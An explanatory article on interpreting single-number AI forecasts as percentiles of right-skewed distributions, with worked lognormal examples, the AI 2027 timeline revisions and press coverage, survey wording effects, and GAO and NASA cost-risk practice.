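# Reading published AI forecasts as percentiles and testing them for optimism

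## What a single forecast number can stand for

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually reach the public as one number, such as the year a capability will arrive, the cost of a data centre, a test score, or the amount of computing needed to train a model. Statisticians call this number a point forecast or point estimate. The forecaster thinks a range of outcomes is possible, some more likely than others, and the published number is one point in that range. It may be the middle, the most likely value, a cautious upper figure, or an organisation's own target date. How often a reader should expect the outcome to exceed the number depends on which of these it is.

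One date for an AI milestone has been published as an aim, a possibility and a prediction. OpenAI has given March 2028 as the date for an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents building it as an aim. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called the date "plausible" in an October 2025 livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information referred to it as a "very specific prediction".

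Suppose the waiting time, counted from September 2026, follows a fairly wide distribution, such as the lognormal with σ = 1 described below. March 2028 is 18 months away, and each reading of that date implies a different forecast. The figures are only illustrations of these readings, not estimates of what OpenAI believes.

| If March 2028 is the forecaster's... | Chance of later arrival | Date with even odds |
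|---|---|---|
| mode (single most likely date) | 84% | autumn 2030 |
| median | 50% | March 2028 |
| mean | 31% | summer 2027 |
| 80th percentile | 20% | spring 2027 |
| target | unknown | unknown |

A target date does not by itself imply a probability of meeting it. A manager may choose a date that the team has a one in ten chance of meeting, because an ambitious date speeds up the work, or a date that the team is almost certain to meet. OpenAI says that by its own metrics it met a companion goal, an "automated research intern" by September 2026, but one success on time is compatible with every row of the table.

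### Percentiles and right skew

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), is the probability that the outcome is at or below x. For an arrival date, F(2030) is the probability that the event has happened by 2030. A percentile is the value at which F reaches a given probability. At the 80th percentile (P80), F is 0.8, so the forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of a higher cost or a later date. The median is the P50. The mode is the value at which the probability density (the slope of the CDF) is highest, and the mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability.

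In a symmetrical bell curve, the mode, median and mean are the same, so it doesn't matter which one a forecaster meant. But delays and overruns have a long tail on the high side, which statisticians call right skew, because a one-week task can't take less than zero time but can take a year. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, gives the simple example of a project that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. Its median is one week, but its mean is 7/6 of a week, about 1.17, because the slowest case takes a full week longer than the median and the fastest saves only half a week.

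One reason to prefer percentiles for arrival dates is that the event may never happen. If a forecaster gives even a 5 percent chance to "never", the mean waiting time is infinite, but the median is still an ordinary date.

### Where the mode and the mean fall

A convenient model for a quantity with a floor at zero and a long upper tail is the lognormal distribution. A waiting time X is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The shape tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. The parameter σ sets the spread: at σ = 0.5 the P90 is 3.6 times the P10, at σ = 1 it is 13 times, and at σ = 1.5 it is 47 times. The three common summaries are

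- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)
- mode = e^(μ − σ²)

The percentiles of the mode and the mean follow from the lognormal CDF, F(x) = Φ((ln x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The logarithm of the mode is μ − σ², so F(mode) = Φ(−σ²/σ) = Φ(−σ). The logarithm of the mean is μ + σ²/2, so F(mean) = Φ(σ/2). Both percentiles depend only on the spread, σ, because μ, the logarithm of the median, cancels out.

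| σ | Mode as a multiple of the median | Percentile of the mode | Mean as a multiple of the median | Percentile of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 31st | 1.13 | 60th |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 16th | 1.65 | 69th |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 7th | 3.08 | 77th |

The less a forecaster knows, the lower the percentile of the "most likely" value. At σ = 1.5 a forecaster who publishes the mode should expect events to come in above it 93 percent of the time, with no bias anywhere in the forecast. (Recovering σ from the few figures that a forecaster publishes is a separate problem.)

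The mode also depends on the scale of measurement, whereas percentiles convert directly from one scale to another. The distribution of log X peaks at μ, but converting μ back into months gives e^μ, which is the median of X and not its mode. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore name different "most likely" values if one thinks in months and the other in doublings.

### Which summary forecasters report

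A request for a "best forecast" doesn't specify which of these summaries is wanted. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for a single number makes sense only if the person asking names the feature wanted, such as the mean or a particular percentile, or tells the forecaster in advance how errors will be penalized. The mean is the best answer if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median is best if the penalty is the error's absolute size. If each month the event comes after the forecast date is penalized four times as heavily as each month it comes before, the best single date is the P80. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the mode as the right answer under an all-or-nothing penalty, which is the same for a near miss as for a large error, and describes that penalty as typically irrelevant in practice.

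Gneiting also simulated what happens when a forecaster gives one summary of the possible values, such as the mean, but is scored by a measure suited to another, such as the median. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always gave the true mean. The "optimist" always answered 5, and the "pessimist" always answered 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and the values were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. When Gneiting measured errors relative to the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average error.

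Professional estimators mean different things by a single number, and some cannot say which they meant. Jørgensen's *The world is skewed* reports a survey of software professionals who had just estimated the effort for four systems and then chose the description closest to what they had meant. For 37 percent, it was the effort needed if almost nothing, or nothing major, went wrong. Another 27 percent meant the most likely effort, 9 percent a cautious figure they were unlikely to exceed, and 5 percent the median. The remaining 22 percent did not know or chose something else. The respondents were describing their estimates after the fact, but the median, which outsiders tend to assume, was the least common definite answer. AI forecasters can be similarly imprecise. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledged in a 2026 interview, AXRP's *50*, that its "most likely" timeline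 could mean a median or a mode.

*Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) used a survey in which the same people gave both a single prediction and a full distribution for US growth and inflation. Most single predictions were close to the centre of the person's own distribution. Those that were not tended to be more favourable about the economy than the distribution was. A point forecast can therefore be optimistic even when the forecaster's underlying beliefs are not.

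### Adding up steps

Many forecasts are sums. A budget adds the costs of components, and a timeline may add the times between successive milestones. The mean of a total equals the sum of the means of its parts, whatever the shapes of the distributions, but this is not generally true of medians or modes.

Suppose a project has ten independent steps, each with a lognormal duration with a median of 1 month and σ = 0.8. The medians sum to 10 months. Each step's mode is e^(−0.64), or about 0.53 months, so the modes sum to 5.3 months. Each step's mean is e^(0.32), or about 1.38 months, so the mean total is 13.8 months. The median total is about 13 months. A simulation can draw a random duration for each step, add the ten, and repeat this many thousands of times. About 17 percent of the simulated totals are 10 months or less, so the sum of the medians is near the 17th percentile of the total, and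 the sum of the modes is well below the 1st percentile.

A normal curve gives a rough check that can be done by hand. With the total's mean of 13.8 months and standard deviation of 4.1 months, the curve puts 10 months at the 18th percentile.

This happens because a lucky step saves less time than an unlucky one loses. A step takes 0.36 months at its P10, which is 0.64 less than its median, and 2.79 months at its P90, which is 1.79 more. With ten steps, a few are nearly certain to run long. A single very uncertain step has the same effect. Bernhardsson adds three tasks that each have a median of 1, with σ of 0.5, 1 and 2, and gets a median total of 4.0 and a mean total of 10.2. The most uncertain task contributes 7.4 of that mean.

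These figures assume that the steps' durations are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten steps lengthen or shorten in the same proportion. The total is then ten times a single step, with a median of exactly 10 months, so the sum of the medians returns to the 50th percentile. The sum of the modes rises only to the 21st, the same percentile as the mode of a single step with σ = 0.8. Long overruns become more likely, however. The mean stays at 13.8 months, but the P80 rises from about 17 months to about 20 because short and long steps no longer offset each other. Real projects fall between independence and perfect correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of any two durations, the sum of the medians is at about the 40th percentile.

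Cost engineers faced this problem long ago. Book (2004), in *How to Make Your Point Estimate Look Like a Cost-Risk Analysis*, writes that the "point estimate" in space and defence programmes had never had a precise definition. It was usually the sum of the parts' most likely costs, and it typically fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of total cost. He also stresses that the risks are correlated, since a heavier radar needs more power and a stronger platform, and a delay in one part means paying the staff of the others for longer.

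A worked example in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, estimates the cost of 32 unmanned aircraft. The most likely costs of seven components add up to $2.47 billion, which is at about the 15th percentile of the simulated total. The median is $2.61 billion and the 80th percentile is $2.79 billion. Most of the seven ranges are narrow, but software has a long upper tail, with a most likely cost of $35.5 million per aircraft, a minimum of $32.3 million and a maximum of $52.5 million. A percentile gives the chance of an overrun but not its size. In this example, the chance of exceeding $2.47 billion is about 85 percent, but the median is only 6 percent higher because the whole distribution is narrow.

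The effect also occurs with other right-skewed curves. Jørgensen's *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates* uses a gamma distribution for ten software tasks, each with a mode of 15 hours and a mean of 20. Together, the tasks have a 99 percent chance of taking more than 150 hours, the sum of the modes, and an 80 percent chance of taking more than 180 hours, roughly the sum of the medians. (The paper once rounds the median of a task down to 17 hours, but its own formula gives 18.4.) Of the 44 software companies whose estimates Jørgensen examined, only two calculated and added means.

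### Three faults that look alike

When an event comes later than the published date, observers tend to call the forecast optimistic. Three different faults can produce that impression.

A forecast has a **shifted centre** when the forecaster's whole distribution lies too early. Suppose the forecaster's median is 10 months, but the true median for events of this kind is 20 months, with σ = 1. Then 76 percent of them arrive after the forecaster's median. This is optimism in the proper sense, a systematic error towards predicting sooner arrival, lower cost or greater capability than what happens.

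A forecast can have the right median but **too little spread**, which makes it overconfident. If the forecaster states σ = 0.5 and the truth is σ = 1, the stated 80 percent range captures only 48 percent of outcomes, and 26 percent fall beyond each end. A critic who counts only the overruns past the stated P90 finds 26 percent instead of 10, and may mistake the overconfidence for optimism. Jørgensen reports a large shortfall of this kind among software professionals, who were asked for ranges with 90 percent certainty but captured the actual effort about 30 percent of the time.

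A **misread percentile** can make a sound distribution look biased. If σ = 1 and the forecaster publishes the mode, 84 percent of events arrive later than that number. A reader who takes it for a median will see a worse record than the biased forecaster's 76 percent, but the fault lies in the communication. A reader who takes a cautious P80 for a median will instead find the forecaster too pessimistic.

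Telling the faults apart requires the forecaster's distribution, or at least a second point on it. The outcome percentile is the value of the forecaster's CDF at the actual outcome. Over many forecasts, these percentiles cluster near 1 if the dates were too early and near both 0 and 1 if the distributions were too narrow. If the only fault is that the reader mistook a mode for a median, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

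Overconfidence about the steps can also cause optimism about the total. The mean of a lognormal step grows with σ, so someone who states too small a σ for every step will compute too small a mean for the total. In the ten-step example, a planner who believes σ = 0.4 and correctly adds the means gets 10.8 months instead of 13.8. Jørgensen found the same effect in PERT, a planning method that estimates the mean of a task as (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum)/6. Given the narrow, symmetrical ranges that companies typically supplied, PERT produced 72 percent of the true mean in one of his scenarios, hardly better than the 70 percent from using the most likely effort alone.

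### Stating the direction of an error

An "optimistic" forecast of a bridge's cost is one that was too low, but the word can be ambiguous for AI because the same quantity may measure both a burden and an advance. Suppose an analyst forecasts that the industry will spend $400 billion on data centres in a year, and it spends $600 billion. The forecast was optimistic about cost but pessimistic about growth, since the industry expanded faster than the analyst expected. It was too low on both readings. Anyone judging a forecast therefore has to say first whether it was too high or too low, and then, if they call it optimistic or pessimistic, say what it was optimistic or pessimistic about.

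| Forecast and outcome (invented figures) | Direction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Capability due in 2028, arrives in 2031 | too early | optimistic about pace |
| Project cost of $1.0 billion, comes to $1.5 billion | too low | optimistic about cost |
| Industry spending of $400 billion, reaches $600 billion | too low | optimistic about cost, pessimistic about growth |
| Test score of 50%, reaches 80% | too low | pessimistic about capability |

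The labels apply whether or not the outcome is welcome. A person who fears advanced AI may see an early date as a gloomy forecast, but if the event comes later, the error still counts as optimism about pace.

For sizes, the natural measure is the actual value divided by the forecast, so the project in the table overran by a factor of 1.5. For dates, the ratio has to compare waiting times from the day of publication, because dividing one calendar year by another is meaningless. If the forecaster named 2028 in 2026 and the capability arrives in 2031, the wait is five years instead of two, a factor of 2.5.

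## What AI forecasters have said their numbers mean

Forecasters often explain which summary of their beliefs a headline number represents, but the explanation may be in a footnote, an interview or a correction months later. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating coding in early 2027. Automated research then takes about a year to produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Many readers assumed the authors expected all this to happen by the year in the title.

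### The year in the title of AI 2027

When work on the AI 2027 scenario began in early 2024, its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group uses the term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By February 2025 he had moved his median to 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), but the scenario kept 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction", meaning the single year he thought most likely, and that it "would be annoying to change".

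Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. He told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for the story's takeoff, or close to the most likely one.

The forecasts that accompanied the scenario show how a forecast can have a mode of 2027 and a much later median. They concern a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder. A company could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, each coding 30 times as fast. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives three overall forecasts, with medians of 2028 (range 2026 to 2040), 2030 (2026 to beyond 2050) and 2033 (2027 to beyond 2050). In every model-based forecast, 2027 was among the most likely years.

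Kokotajlo's median of 2028 means he gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. His mode and median can be used to estimate this chance roughly, assuming a lognormal distribution. Counting from April 2025, the mode (mid-2027) is 27 months away, the end of 2027 is 33 and the median (mid-2028) is 39. In a lognormal distribution the median divided by the mode is e^(σ²), so σ = √ln(39/27), or about 0.61. The probability of arrival within 33 months is then Φ(ln(33/39)/0.61), or about 39 percent. If his median was the end of 2028, the date he gave in an online discussion after publication, the probability falls to 33 percent. The same calculation with Lifland's median of 2031 gives 21 percent. All three percentages depend on the lognormal assumption, and neither man stated them.

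Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is close to the figure for Lifland. Faster scenarios have earlier arrival dates, so this is a P20 for the arrival date, with 80 percent of the probability on later dates.

Some readers thought it misleading to build a scenario around a year earlier than any author's median. One co-author replied that using the mode was fine if it lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. On the reconstructed curves, the middle of 2027 is at the 27th percentile for Kokotajlo and the 16th for Lifland, so it is within that range for both, though only barely for Lifland. The mode of a lognormal distribution falls below the 15th percentile once σ exceeds about 1.04, and many people are more uncertain than that about AGI.

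The AI Futures Project also compiled the two men's medians over the years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

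The forecasts in the table are less uniform than they look. Some of Kokotajlo's statements were about related milestones, such as the automation of 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and some of the oldest medians are guesses based on other percentiles. In early 2020, for example, he gave a 40 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, from which Lifland estimated a median of "maybe something like 2050".

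### Median dates and median parameters

The group's clarification distinguishes three numbers that readers had confused: the modal year, the median arrival date, and the "arrival date with median parameters", which is the date a model produces in a single run with each input set to its median.

To get a median arrival date from the same model, the forecaster runs it many times with randomly drawn inputs, as in the ten-step simulation described earlier, and takes the median of the resulting dates. The AI Futures Project warns that the two results sometimes differ significantly.

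If a model adds up successive phases, the output with median parameters is usually earlier than the median output, just as the medians in the ten-step project summed to less than the median total. But it can also be later. Suppose two independent routes to AGI are each equally likely to take half a year, one year or two years, and only the faster one matters. The output with median parameters is one year, but in five of the nine equally likely combinations at least one route takes half a year, so the median output is half a year. A reader therefore can't correct a median-parameter date by always moving it later.

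Correlation between successive phases narrows the gap, as it did in the ten-step project. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks the time until full coding automation is quite correlated with the time from then to AGI, because both depend on how much capability a given amount of computing and research produces.

A forecaster's own estimate may also differ from the model's. In April 2025 the two versions of the group's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the possibility that the model was wrong or missing something. In January 2026 he put full coding automation about a year and a half later than the newer model did, but AGI a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The group calls these adjusted figures "all-things-considered" forecasts. The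 model's outputs also contain a good deal of opinion. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### How newspapers overstated the change

Press coverage began to omit the qualifications attached to the scenario year early on. In May 2025 the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, under the line "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast.

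The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a different statistic, the new model's output at median parameters. The articles presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, but it used Lifland's parameters, which the model's website displayed by default. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

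Other outlets described the old 2027 forecast in different ways. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly called it a "most likely" guess and noted that some of the team had longer timelines. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called it a "central estimate", which sounds more like a median, and compared it with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and around 2034 for superintelligence.

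| Comparison | Old date | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Scenario year and press date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

The first two shifts follow the group's convention of reading a bare year as the middle of that year. The newspapers had the direction right, since both men had moved their medians later, but the largest apparent shift was at least twice either man's actual change. The group conceded that the mistake was easy to make, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode prominently. Within three months, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had partly reversed the delay, moving his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an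 AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

### Stories built from likely steps

Critics of *AI 2027* have also argued that a scenario can be too fast even if every event in it is the most likely one at that point. If a writer builds a story by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next until it reaches AGI, each step takes its modal time. For the ten-step project, such a story would finish in 5.3 months, the sum of the modes, but the most likely total is about 12 months.

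Lifland accepts that choosing the most likely event at every point has a problem, though he emphasizes a different one. He told AXRP that the result might be "a bit degenerate", because it would leave out surprises. If a drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any single month omits it, but it has a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years. He thinks the team probably included too few such events. This omission could skew a scenario's timeline in either direction, since a missing breakthrough would make it too slow and a missing disaster could make it too fast.

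Lifland has said that by "mode" he meant the single most likely year for a superhuman coder, not a total of likely steps. He argues that for non-numerical choices, the mode depends on how the author divides up the possibilities. If an author splits an AI's possible harmful goals into enough varieties, a well-behaved AI becomes the most likely single outcome, even if the harmful varieties are more probable in total. The team therefore decided first whether the AI's goals would match those of humans, and then chose specific goals.

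The way the team chose the year also supports Lifland. The team started with Kokotajlo's overall median for AGI and fitted the story to that date. The stepwise argument is therefore a weak objection to 2027 itself. It is a stronger objection to the spacing of events within the story, and to any scenario whose author works out the end date while writing.

### The wording of a survey question

Even when researchers ask explicitly for a 50 percent date, the answer depends on the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation.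 Both questions were about feasibility, not actual use.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two question wordings. Half gave the number of years until the event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers before any curve fitting.

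| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% probability | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% probability | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% probability | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For all tasks, participants asked to name a year reached 50 percent at 20 years, while those asked for a probability reached it only at 40. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random, so differences in expertise or temperament are unlikely to explain the gap. The wording changed the answers, and nothing in the survey shows which version is closer to what the participants believed. The gap remains after curve fitting, which gives 17 years for the year wording and 34 for the probability wording. The published median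 of 2047, or 24 years after the survey, combines the two.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, 20 years against 70. It is also hard to reconcile with the definitions, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years in their combined forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but do not know the cause. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Participants answered the occupations question after others about particular jobs, including one for which they had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of a hard case first may have made full automation seem further away.

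The "median answer" is a percentile of the participants' answers, not of one person's uncertainty. For all tasks, the 15th percentile of the answers to the 50 percent question was 7 years and the 85th was 50 years. This range measures disagreement among experts. The mean was 1,310 years because a few participants gave enormous numbers.

Adamczewski advises against reporting only the median year. He prefers to combine the results for tasks and occupations and report a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. That makes 2048 a P20, whereas 2047 is a P50 in the original analysis of tasks alone. He also finds that other writers have reported the tasks result much more widely than the occupations result, so the familiar survey date is the earlier of the two.

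### Targets and conditional forecasts

Some dates have no percentile. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, discussed above, is a target. Altman has said that the company may fail to meet it, but any probability of success well below 100 percent would fit that statement.

Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner, would be better. Using a more exact definition, it puts the chance at around 6 percent, which makes early 2027 roughly the 6th percentile of its author's distribution. This doesn't show what percentile Anthropic had in mind.

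Summaries of expert opinion can hide which percentile a date represents. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions company dates of 2027 and 2028 alongside survey medians of 2047 and 2116 and an aggregate of prediction sites that gives 50 percent by 2030. The companies may be more confident of rapid progress, or their dates may be lower percentiles. A forecast discussed on Astral Codex Ten avoids this problem by giving a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. That makes 2027 the P25, although "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year.

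A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else is true. Since August 2026 the AI Futures authors have forecast when milestones would arrive if progress went as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. They acknowledged that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. If their medians changed in August 2026, the cause may therefore be the new question as well as new beliefs.

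Dropping the condition can move the median substantially. Suppose the wait at full speed is lognormal, with a median of 24 months and σ = 1, and there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown that would double the wait. The overall median is then about 32 months. A reader who takes the conditional 24 months as an unconditional forecast will expect the event about eight months too soon. If the slowdown occurs, the outcome is not a straightforward test of the forecast.

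### A procedure for classifying a published number

1. Find the forecaster's own document and note the publication date, the exact milestone and whether a bare year means its start, middle or end.
2. Identify whose number it is. It may be one person's belief, a model's output or a summary of many people's answers. For a model, check whether someone ran it once with median parameters or took the median of many simulations.
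3. Look for a probability. "A 25 percent chance by 2027" makes 2027 the P25, and "even odds" makes a date the P50. Convert percentiles of speed into percentiles of dates.
4. If the forecaster says "most likely", record a mode, usually somewhere below the P50, unless the document shows that they meant a median.
5. If the document gives a goal or a bare date without a probability, record the percentile as unknown. Do not enter it as a median.
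6. Write down any condition, such as uninterrupted science or the absence of regulation.
7. Before measuring a change between two forecasts, check that the person, milestone, summary and condition are the same in both.

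## What finished projects show about point estimates

Cost engineers, unlike most AI forecasters, routinely calculate which percentile a published number represents. Governments that pay for railways, bridges and spacecraft want to know how likely a budget is to be enough. Most of these projects eventually end, so anyone can compare the stated odds with the final cost.

### The cumulative cost curve

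To find the percentile of a point estimate, an estimator gives each component of the project a range of possible costs. A simulation like the one for the ten-step project then produces the CDF of the total cost, which cost engineers call an S curve because of its shape. The curve's height at the point estimate is the probability that the project will cost no more than that. This probability is usually below 50 percent because the point estimate is often the sum of the components' most likely costs.

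An example in GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* starts from a point estimate of $825,000. The contingency is the money a manager adds to reach a chosen percentile.

| Budget | Chance of staying within it | Contingency |
|---|---|---|
| $825,000 (point estimate) | about 40% | none |
| $908,000 | 50% | $83,000 |
| $1,096,000 | 70% | $271,000 |

A point estimate's percentile depends on the ranges the estimator chose. In GAO's example of 32 unmanned aircraft, cost ranges for the components put the point estimate of $2.47 billion at about the 15th percentile. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* uses the same aircraft and point estimate but models specific risks, such as an 80 percent chance that material arrives late or defective and raises the affected costs by up to 30 percent. It also allows for errors in judging the size of the software, which can multiply the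 software's cost by anything from 0.76 to 1.40. This analysis puts the point estimate at about the 1st percentile and raises the P80 from $2.79 billion to $3.08 billion.

A calculated percentile is itself a forecast and can be wrong, often because experts state ranges that are too narrow. GAO notes that experts' minimum and maximum have covered only 60 to 85 percent of possible outcomes.

### Rules about which percentile to budget

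GAO does not recommend a particular percentile. According to GAO's *Cost Contingency*, managers commonly budget to the mean, which tends to fall between the 55th and 65th percentiles, and may budget to the 70th or 80th for a risky programme. Doing this for every programme ties up too much money, because the programmes are unlikely to all overrun at once. If an agency budgets each one at its 80th percentile, the total can exceed the 95th percentile for the whole portfolio. Adding up most likely costs has the opposite effect and gives a total that is too low.

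NASA's formal rule uses a joint confidence level (JCL), the probability that a project will both cost no more than its target and finish by its target date (NASA, 2012). If a project had an 80 percent chance of meeting each target, and the two were independent, its JCL would be 64 percent. A budget at a 70 percent JCL is therefore at or above the 70th percentile for cost alone.

According to *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019), NASA must budget a project at the 70 percent confidence level when approving it for construction, and must provide funding equivalent to at least the 50 percent level, unless the responsible official approves something else. An earlier version of the rules also required officials to justify in writing any budget below the 70 percent level at a preceding review.

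One project can therefore have two official numbers. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's major projects, describes a "management agreement", which binds the project manager, and a higher "agency baseline commitment", against which Congress measures performance. Headquarters can hold the difference in reserve. A project can also have two launch dates. In July 2026, the Roman Space Telescope project had a committed launch date of May 2027 but was aiming for August 2026. If only one of these dates is quoted without its label, readers can't tell whether it is the commitment or the target.

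### How NASA's projects turned out

Prince compared 13 missions that had a JCL with 25 that did not. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0 percent with a JCL and 27.5 percent without one, and schedules by 29.1 and 27.7 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant. In *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth*, Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018) concluded instead that NASA's move to probabilistic budgets had the intended effect.

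The choice of starting figure matters a great deal here. Prince measured growth from the project team's own estimate at the preliminary design review, but the JCL determines the agency's baseline, which includes extra reserves. For 13 science missions, he reports average growth of 20.4 percent from the team's estimate and 4.5 percent from the agency's baseline. The Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, a set of four satellites, came in 46 percent above the first and 2 percent above the second. (The two measures also cover somewhat different costs, since Prince left out launch vehicles and operations.)

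If the baselines were true P70s, about 70 percent of missions should finish within them. In Prince's figures, 6 of the 11 missions with both a JCL and a listed agency baseline finished at or below that baseline. With true P70s, a count of 6 or fewer would occur about one time in five, and with P50s, a count of 6 or more would occur half the time. Eleven missions are therefore too few to tell whether NASA's baselines were P70s or P50s.

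A larger sample is less favourable. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 major projects that had finished development or were in its final phase. Of these, 23 (43 percent) exceeded their baselines by at least 15 percent. If the baselines were P70s, no more than about 30 percent of projects should have exceeded them by any amount. Some of these baselines predate the JCL rule of 2009, so the result is not a clean test of the policy, but it does show that a reader who had treated NASA's baselines in general as P70s would have been too confident.

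The risk models may be part of the problem. According to SpaceRef, auditors who examined nine NASA projects in depth found significant weaknesses in scheduling, risk assessment and cost estimating in five of them.

The overruns also have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Three projects in NASA's Artemis moon programme together overran by nearly $7 billion, almost half the total for all 53 projects.

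Unfinished projects can make a record look better than it is. In GAO's 2026 review, 11 of 18 projects showed no cost overrun, but most of those were still under way, and projects seldom report overruns in their first year of development. Of the four projects that completed development during the review, the space probe IMAP cost 3.8 percent less than its baseline, and the other three cost 47, 51 and 64 percent more than theirs. These four are also a biased sample, because a late project has more years in which to appear on the list.

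Resetting the baseline has a similar effect. NASA's experimental quiet supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, a year after its revised date but nearly four years after its original date of January 2022.

### Reference class forecasting

A simulated cost curve depends on what the estimator imagines might go wrong. Reference class forecasting instead uses what happened to similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, by the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, describes the method's first practical use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh.

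1. Collect finished projects of the same type, including the embarrassing ones.
2. Divide each project's actual cost by its estimated cost, after removing inflation.
3. Rank the ratios from lowest to highest.
4. Find the share of ratios at or below 1. This is the empirical percentile of the estimates.
5. Find the ratio that half of the projects stayed within, and the ratio that 80 percent stayed within. Subtracting 1 from each gives the uplift, the percentage to add for a P50 or a P80.
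6. Apply the uplift to the new project's estimate.

In an invented example, ten projects have ratios of actual to estimated cost of 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6. Two met their estimates, so a typical estimate in this class is a P20, whatever its author intended. Five projects stayed within 1.2 times their estimates and eight within 1.5 times. A planner with a new estimate of $200 million would therefore budget $240 million for even odds of staying within budget, or $300 million for an 80 percent chance.

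Britain's Department for Transport published uplifts of this kind in its guidance *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004). The last two columns show them applied to an estimate of £100 million.

| Type of project | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | P50 budget | P80 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | £115 million | £132 million |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | £140 million | £157 million |
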